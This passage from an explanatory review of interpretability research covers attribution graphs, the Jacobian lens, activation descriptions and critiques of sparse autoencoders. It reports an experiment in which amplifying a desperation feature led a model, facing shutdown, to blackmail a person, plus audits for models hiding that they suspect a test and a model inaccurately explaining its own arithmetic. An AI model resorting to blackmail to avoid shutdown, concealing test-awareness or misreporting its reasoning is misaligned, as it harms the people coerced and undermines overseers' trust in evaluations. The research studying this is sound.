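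### A copy of the model made of features

The researchers then replaced all the MLP blocks with the transcoder and called the result a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To exclude the easiest predictions, the test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a higher reconstruction error than the one for the small model (21.7% compared with 11.5%), so the match rate for Haiku may be lower than 50%.

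To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model in two ways. They run the original model and record the difference between each MLP block's real output and the transcoder's version, then add this difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the factors that rescale activations between layers and the attention patterns, so that every head gives each earlier token the same weight as in the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features reach the answer in the same way as the neurons.

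Once these parts are fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight combines every fixed route from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature's total input is the sum of all the influences on it. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature might receive 2.5 from "Dallas" features, 1.0 from features for other words, −0.3 from a feature that inhibits it, and 0.4 from error terms. Its total would be 3.6, or 1.1 without the "Dallas" features.

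### Building and pruning the graph

An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is to prune the graph.

A feature can affect the answer through many intermediate features, so pruning has to take indirect routes into account. Let A be a table of the strengths of all direct connections, ignoring whether they are positive or negative, and scaled so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. The table A² then gives the strengths of all two-step routes, A³ those of three-step routes, and so on. Their sum is

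B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers remove nodes and arrows that have little total influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand. In a prompt about an acronym, for example, three features for the word "digital" belonged together because all that mattered was the letter D.

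The graph describes the corrected copy, so researchers last test the graph's predictions on the original model. They suppress or activate a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the results, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit. They regard changes in the output as the most important check, because some of the predicted changes in other features follow automatically from how they intervene.

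### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activated a group labelled "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activated "say Austin" features and directly raised the score of "Austin". "Dallas" features also had direct positive connections to "Austin" features.

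Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by inhibiting groups of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activations. They also found features for California by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, then substituted these for the Texas features when the model ran on the original prompt.

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
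| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens, while "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model completes the sentence with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most informative because a model that had only memorised that this sentence ends in "Austin" would not produce the capital of California when the state inside it was changed. Some later part of the model must take whichever state is represented and retrieve its capital. The researchers also swapped in places that were not US states, but they needed a stronger intervention to change the answer, which suggests that such features fit less naturally into this circuit.

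The experiment does not rule out the shortcut, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both routes at the same time. Their diagram also simplifies what the features represent. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, a detail that makes no difference for this prompt but could matter for another.

### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Haiku represented possible rhymes before it began writing a line of poetry. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end.

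Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a line that ended in "habit" instead. Changing the same features at any other token had no effect on the last word. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, including "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. One line about a box of books became one about stories that "make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

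For 36 + 59, Haiku uses several routes at once. One estimates the answer at about 92, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another works out that the last digit is 5, using a feature that responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. But when they suppressed the final 9, it answered 91, whereas adding 6 and 6 in the last column would have given 92.

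The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995 from volume number 36, because each volume's year is its number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. The researchers had identified the feature's role in a different setting, so this result makes it more likely that the feature performs a general step in addition.

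When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this longer conversation still contained the same estimating and last-digit features. They think that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate them by a separate process. A model's account of its own reasoning can therefore describe a correct method that the model didn't use.

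### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published only successful cases, which they describe as a biased sample. Even in these cases, they say, the explanation covers only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The most serious gap comes from freezing the attention patterns. A graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why a head attended to that token. In one test, the text mentioned Aunt Sally and later reached the word "Aunt" again. The graph traced the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but left out the matching of the two "Aunts", which researchers had already explained in 2021 with induction heads. When Haiku chose 1945 from three dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how it identified the right one.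 In July 2025, Anthropic published a way to explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add this information to the graphs.

Error terms also leave steps missing, because they influence features but have no explanation of their own. One prompt used scrambled letters to request malicious code. Error terms accounted for nearly everything at the scrambled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

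The graphs also omit inactive features, although a feature's absence can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To find these features, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically on the small model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When they changed activations in both the corrected copy and the original, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged greatly over many layers, so the long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than its individual links.

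Other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models, as Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe. The Circuit Tracer library supports models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and the research group EleutherAI released a separate library. Researchers can also build the graphs from a model's own neurons, although neurons scored worse than transcoder features in the 2025 tests.

### What a successful intervention establishes

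Two features can look alike and be active on the same token while only one affects the answer. In a preliminary study from May 2026, Anthropic found two features related to the colour green that were both active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

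Correlation could not have distinguished these features, and an intervention on the first prompt alone would have suggested that the second feature had no role. An intervention shows that changing a part in a certain way changes the output on a certain prompt, but not that the model uses the same part on other prompts or that no other part could serve the same function.

Features are often narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so an explanation of one "during" would not fully apply to another. The interventions also tend to be forceful, and some worked only at several times the normal activation. Researchers often tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

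Evidence that a mechanism is general has to come from different prompts. Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced its antonym features with synonym features found using an English prompt, it gave a synonym in all three languages. They had to activate the features at about four times their normal level. The result is good evidence that the model uses a shared step for all three languages, though the researchers also found that it treats English as a default to some extent.

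### Implanted thoughts and emotions

In October 2025, Anthropic reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. In the basic experiment, researchers add the representation of a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an implanted thought. To obtain the representation of lightning, for example, they record the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about lightning" and subtract the average for many other concepts. Because they know which concept they added, they can check the model's answer.

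Adding "lightning" might simply make the model more likely to say "lightning", without the model detecting anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, addressed part of this objection by adding the concept only while the model was processing the user's message. The model named the concept only when it reached the point in its reply where it had to report the thought, and it named the right one in most trials.

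In this version, the researchers wrote the start of the reply, in which the model claims to have detected a thought. The result therefore shows that the model can identify an implanted concept, but not that it would notice one unprompted. When the researchers implanted nothing, the model's most likely answer was "elephant".

In April 2026, Anthropic found that emotion concepts influence the outputs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its preliminary study the next month tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to blackmail the person. Anthropic found that increasing one of the features made the model commit blackmail, while increasing the others had no effect. The effective feature was connected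 to features for acting out of desperation, and the others were connected to features for discussing it.

The result doesn't show how often desperation features cause harmful behaviour in ordinary use, or that the model feels desperate.

### A workspace of unspoken words

The swap from Texas to California was a single example. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested similar swaps on many prompts, using a method that doesn't require training a transcoder. They wanted to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does.

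Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the residual stream at the end of the model. The effect depends on the prompt, so they average it over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(l)

Here h(l) is a token's list of numbers at layer l. Multiplying h(l) by J(l) and then applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones h(l) would tend to make the model say, now or later. The method also gives each word a direction in activation space, which researchers can use to change what the model represents.

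On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left everything else the same. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Testing many prompts gives stronger evidence of multi-step reasoning than a few chosen examples, and it also measures how often the method fails.

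A swap could work just because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it retrieves the number of legs.

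The J-space is the part of an activation that a small number of word directions can reproduce. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but seems to have an outsized role in reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split this representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the larger outside part. When they also prevented the outside part from altering the J-space later on, the success rate for swapping the outside part fell to 6%.

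A model can also use the same representation to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers succeeded, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

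Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in its lens readings whether it was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, or continuing the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the language it named and switched the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, so the word's presence in the readings did not show whether the model was using it.

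Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token led to a similar division. This reduced accuracy on multi-step questions almost to zero across a wide range of layers, while scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and sentiment classification stayed about the same. The model did much better on school mathematics problems if it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally.

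The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the human brain becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many separate processes can use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe such information, control it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has similar functions, but take no position on whether models have experiences. They also point out differences, such as the lack of the recurrent loops that the theory describes in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, agree in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that there are several close similarities. Their commentary grew out of discussions with one of the researchers and partly influenced the paper while it was in progress.

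The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, and some of its readings make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues cannot yet predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, so the workspace is a promising description of some kinds of reasoning but not a complete account of how these models think.

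### Training models to describe activations

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in full sentences. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues introduced activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations. To train and check an oracle, researchers record a model's activations as it reads a text they know, such as a chatbot's instructions, and ask the oracle about that text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach needs examples with known answers, but the most interesting questions are often about things that nobody can look up in the text.

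Their alternative uses two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The researchers measure success as

1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Both models first learn from summaries of the text before each activation, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

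A good reconstruction shows that a description contains useful information, but not that every sentence in it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether changing a description would change the model's behaviour. They returned to the poem about the carrot, using Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the description of the activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference between them to steer the model. It then most often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

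The researchers had to test some claims less directly. Anthropic used the method in pre-release audits to look for cases where a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Nobody can observe such a suspicion, so the researchers made the test prompts more realistic and found that the descriptions then mentioned testing less often.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for repeated themes and use other methods to check them.

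## Controls and comparisons: when explanations failed

A feature's label or a circuit diagram can be plausible but wrong. From 2021, several groups tested interpretability tools instead of using them to study networks. Some applied a tool to a network that had learned nothing, or ran it twice to see if the results agreed. Others compared it with a simpler method on a task where they could measure success.

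### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and ran them through Google's language model BERT. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the model's last layer, then chose one of those numbers and read the ten sentences where it was highest. The paper calls these numbers neurons, although they are entries in the layer's output rather than hidden units of an MLP block.

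The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly had a different pattern in each collection of text. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who used only one collection would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

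Two people then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

BERT places similar sentences close together in activation space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of that space, so the sentences furthest along the same direction show a different pattern in a new collection.

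The study gives reason to doubt labels based on the top examples from a single kind of text, but it does not show that directions have no stable meaning. Within one collection, about a quarter of the word–neuron pairs showed a steady rise or fall in the word's frequency as the neuron's value rose. Only 7.4% showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every label on several datasets.

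Steering offers another check on a feature's label. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that if raising a feature produces the labelled topic, the label can't just be an accident of the texts used to find it. But in 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce the predicted output by activating a route through the network that the model does not normally use. They called this an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that this definition of an illusion would also rule out good explanations. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method, but agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

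### Finding a fact and changing it

Causal tracing is a method for finding where a model holds information about a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

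tracing effect = (p restored − p noised) / (p original − p noised)

If the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5, so those activations carry enough information to recover half of what the noise destroyed.

ROME's developers used tracing results, averaged over many facts, to decide which MLP block to edit. The method changes that block's weights so that the model gives a new answer, such as a false location for a landmark. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked the reasoning fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. If it helps to edit a fact where the model stores it, edits to a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

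Causal tracing results did not predict how well editing a fact would work. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Edits had an average success score above 96% in every layer tested except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain, but the researchers reached the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

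The finding also weakens a common way of confirming a location, which is to change that part of the model and see whether the behaviour changes. ROME searches for weights that produce the desired answer, so it can succeed in a layer that tracing did not pick out. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence about a model's normal steps, because the researchers did not train anything to produce "Sacramento".

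Hase and colleagues still considered causal tracing a reasonable way to find where a model represents a fact. They designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, and on that task the tracing results were related to editing success. Even so, the best strategy was to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

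If a tool finds equally good explanations in a network with random weights, the quality of its explanations is not evidence that a trained network has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this test to sparse autoencoders. They took Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and trained autoencoders on the residual streams of both the original and random models.

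The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, based on example texts. It then read new examples with certain tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether those tokens activated the feature. The scores measured how accurate these judgments were. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was clearer in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

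In a further control, the researchers replaced the trained model's usual starting list of numbers for each token with fresh random numbers, so the same word was represented differently each time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, which shows that the test does not give high scores to just any label.

A random network can score well because it still processes each word consistently. If "cat" always starts with the same list of numbers, an autoencoder can learn a feature for "cat", and "the word cat" will be an accurate label. The text may also have a sparse structure that survives random processing. Suppose a token's list x is a sum of a few directions from a table D, with amounts z. Multiplying by random weights W gives

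Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few amounts still describe the result. Heap and colleagues found some support for this idea in small artificial networks, but did not show that it explains the Pythia results.

The scores had missed a difference between the random and trained models. In the random models, features tended to respond to one token or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

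The study therefore weakens the case for inferring from a high average score that an autoencoder has found learned computation. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders find no more in trained models than in random ones. Their result also does not explain away features with much stronger evidence, such as the coding-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, which researchers had also tested by steering.

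### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional situations.

The mistake was failing to correct for the number of tests. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If 10,000 volumes contain only noise, about 500 will pass a test that noise passes 5% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 5% to 0.0005%.

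*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and demonstrates it on BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looked for correlations between its activations and whether the review was positive. Several correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, and a probe also predicted the sentiment with some success.

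Correcting for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations, but not an effect that is well above chance yet no larger than in a random network. A network with random weights still produces different activations for "awful" and "wonderful", so a probe can learn to distinguish them even though the network has learned nothing.

The proposed remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on random copies of the network. With B copies, the p-value is

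p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + B)

Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on the trained network and less accurate on all 20 random copies. Then p = 1/21, or 0.048. If three copies reach 80% or more, p = 4/21, or 0.19, and the result is no longer convincing. The comparison takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the original model.

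Researchers can also shuffle the labels, randomise only one part of the network, use a partly trained version, or rotate the activations. *Network Dissection* used random rotation in 2017 to test whether individual units were more interpretable than random combinations of units.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* identifies a deeper problem. Several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well, and better statistics alone will not solve this. One cause is redundancy, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, which also complicates ablation. Exhaustive searches of tiny networks have found many different circuits for the same behaviour.

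The paper treats an explanation e as a simpler model that has to predict the answers to a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation were zero. The error of an explanation is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. If two explanations tie for the lowest error, the experiments cannot decide between them, and researchers should report both. More varied interventions may break the tie, while asking fewer questions never will.

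Some researchers believe that each network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. The paper argues that they too need evidence that singles out one algorithm. Others expect better methods to solve these problems, but many improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on what a probe can learn, are themselves statistical controls. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

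The argument is weaker against the best case studies. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of 433 neurons with values from a formula, their network could still add. A random network could not have passed that test because it cannot add.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. If there is one correct list of features and the method finds it, every run should produce the same features.

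An autoencoder's features have no fixed order, so the researchers first paired each feature in one run with a feature in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, and both cosines were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 46° or less).

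Two runs with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the runs shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any other.

Features shared between runs had better labels on average, but many of the others also made sense. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. A single run therefore misses features that people could have understood.

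The amount of agreement depends on the method. Autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty agreed more than those with TopK, and earlier studies of smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that they shared over 90% of their features. Longer training increased agreement, but longer lists of features reduced it, which weakens the hope that larger autoencoders would converge on a complete list.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, and found that the stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable features individually had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

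Unstable features can still reflect something real. Suppose a model represents a concept as a position on a plane. One run might describe the plane with two directions and the next run with two others, so no single feature would match even though both pairs describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which they knew the true features.

These results count against treating an autoencoder's output as the list of features a model uses. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating it as one useful way of dividing up activation space. A model's own neurons do not vary in this way, because finding them does not require training a second network. By late 2026, some researchers were returning to the study of neurons.

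### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Other researchers compared autoencoders with simpler methods on practical tasks to see whether they could be useful despite their flaws. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether autoencoder features could help detect harmful requests to a chatbot.

Researchers expected probes that use only a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar prompts than ordinary linear probes. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can pick up coincidences in its training data. A probe limited to a few features should pick up fewer of them.

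The 4,046 training prompts were harmful requests from one collection and harmless instructions from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. The researchers made other requests harmless by asking only for something like the number of words in them. The 3,850 test prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

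The measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The linear probe, applied to the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

No single autoencoder feature could fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features did fit it and also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were noticeably worse on the unfamiliar set. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

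The problem arose partly because the autoencoder lost information. On familiar prompts, a linear probe trained on its reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower.

Smith and colleagues could not tell how much the autoencoder contributed to the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect list of features would not help. Or the autoencoder may lack the relevant features, or represent coincidences in the data as clearly as the real signal. The researchers ended up unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe. Their result is strong evidence against using current autoencoders for this kind of detector, but weaker evidence about whether the features are real.

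The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless collection contained questions. Correcting this flaw also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study of many classification tasks, found that probes based on autoencoders sometimes performed best on individual datasets. But adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results, and simpler methods could also find flaws in datasets. Smith and colleagues note, however, that Anthropic researchers had found autoencoder features slightly better for detecting the misuse of biology.

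After these results, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. This was a step towards the broader change of strategy that Nanda (2025) described that December in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team still expected autoencoders to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. The parallel study's researchers, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, likewise thought it reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions, as long as nobody took this to mean that the current ones were great.

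### AxBench and the replies

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen methods of detecting concepts and steering models. For each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope features. They created 144 training examples for each concept, half with the concept and half without.

To test steering, they had the model follow everyday instructions while each method tried to introduce the concept. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

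score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. A method that makes a model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly therefore scores zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words (prompting) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | not tested | 0.615 |
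| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference in means is one of the simplest methods. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat autoencoder features on both tasks. In a concept-by-concept comparison of the two methods' steering, its win rate was 59%, counting each tie as half a win.

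The low detection score for autoencoders is partly a labelling problem. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose a feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, although counting words did almost as well, and steering did not improve. The linear probe was also among the best at detection but among the worst at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well does not necessarily steer the model well.

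AxBench weakens the claim that autoencoders offer the best control over a model when someone already knows which concept they want. It does not test whether autoencoders can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The simpler methods cannot do this because they need labelled examples. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

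Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attributed poor steering results to the choice of features. They distinguished input features, which respond to certain words, from output features, which make the model produce certain words. One feature in an early layer responded to "primary". Strongly raising its activation made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in a later layer did not respond most strongly to words for hair, but raising its activation made the model describe a girl's messy hair.

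To find output features, the researchers raised each feature once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether the words its direction favoured became likely. They then discarded the features that scored low and repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, as Arad and colleagues reran it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
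| The same, using only the strongest output features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but in layer 31 most of it came from rerunning the test, before they discarded any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unreliable AI judge could explain the discrepancy. The filtered averages also exclude concepts whose features failed the test, while the averages for the other methods include them. The study shows that some features steer well and that researchers can identify them with little computation, but not that every concept has a good feature.

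Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with users' tags, such as "baseball". They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma 2 9B and matched features to the posts' tags. With these labels, steering on several forums was about as good as the LoRA result from AxBench. The gap between autoencoders and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept.

This comparison also favours concepts that have a well-matched feature, and the tags were simpler than AxBench's labels, which helped prompting too. The paper's full title says that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but the paper reports that prompting still gave better results overall. It describes steering as controlled damage to a model, which makes steering more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

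*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the strongest statistical link to a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering. Features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. If an autoencoder has split one concept into several features, researchers may be able to steer models better by using those features together.

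## Audits of neurons: were networks readable all along?

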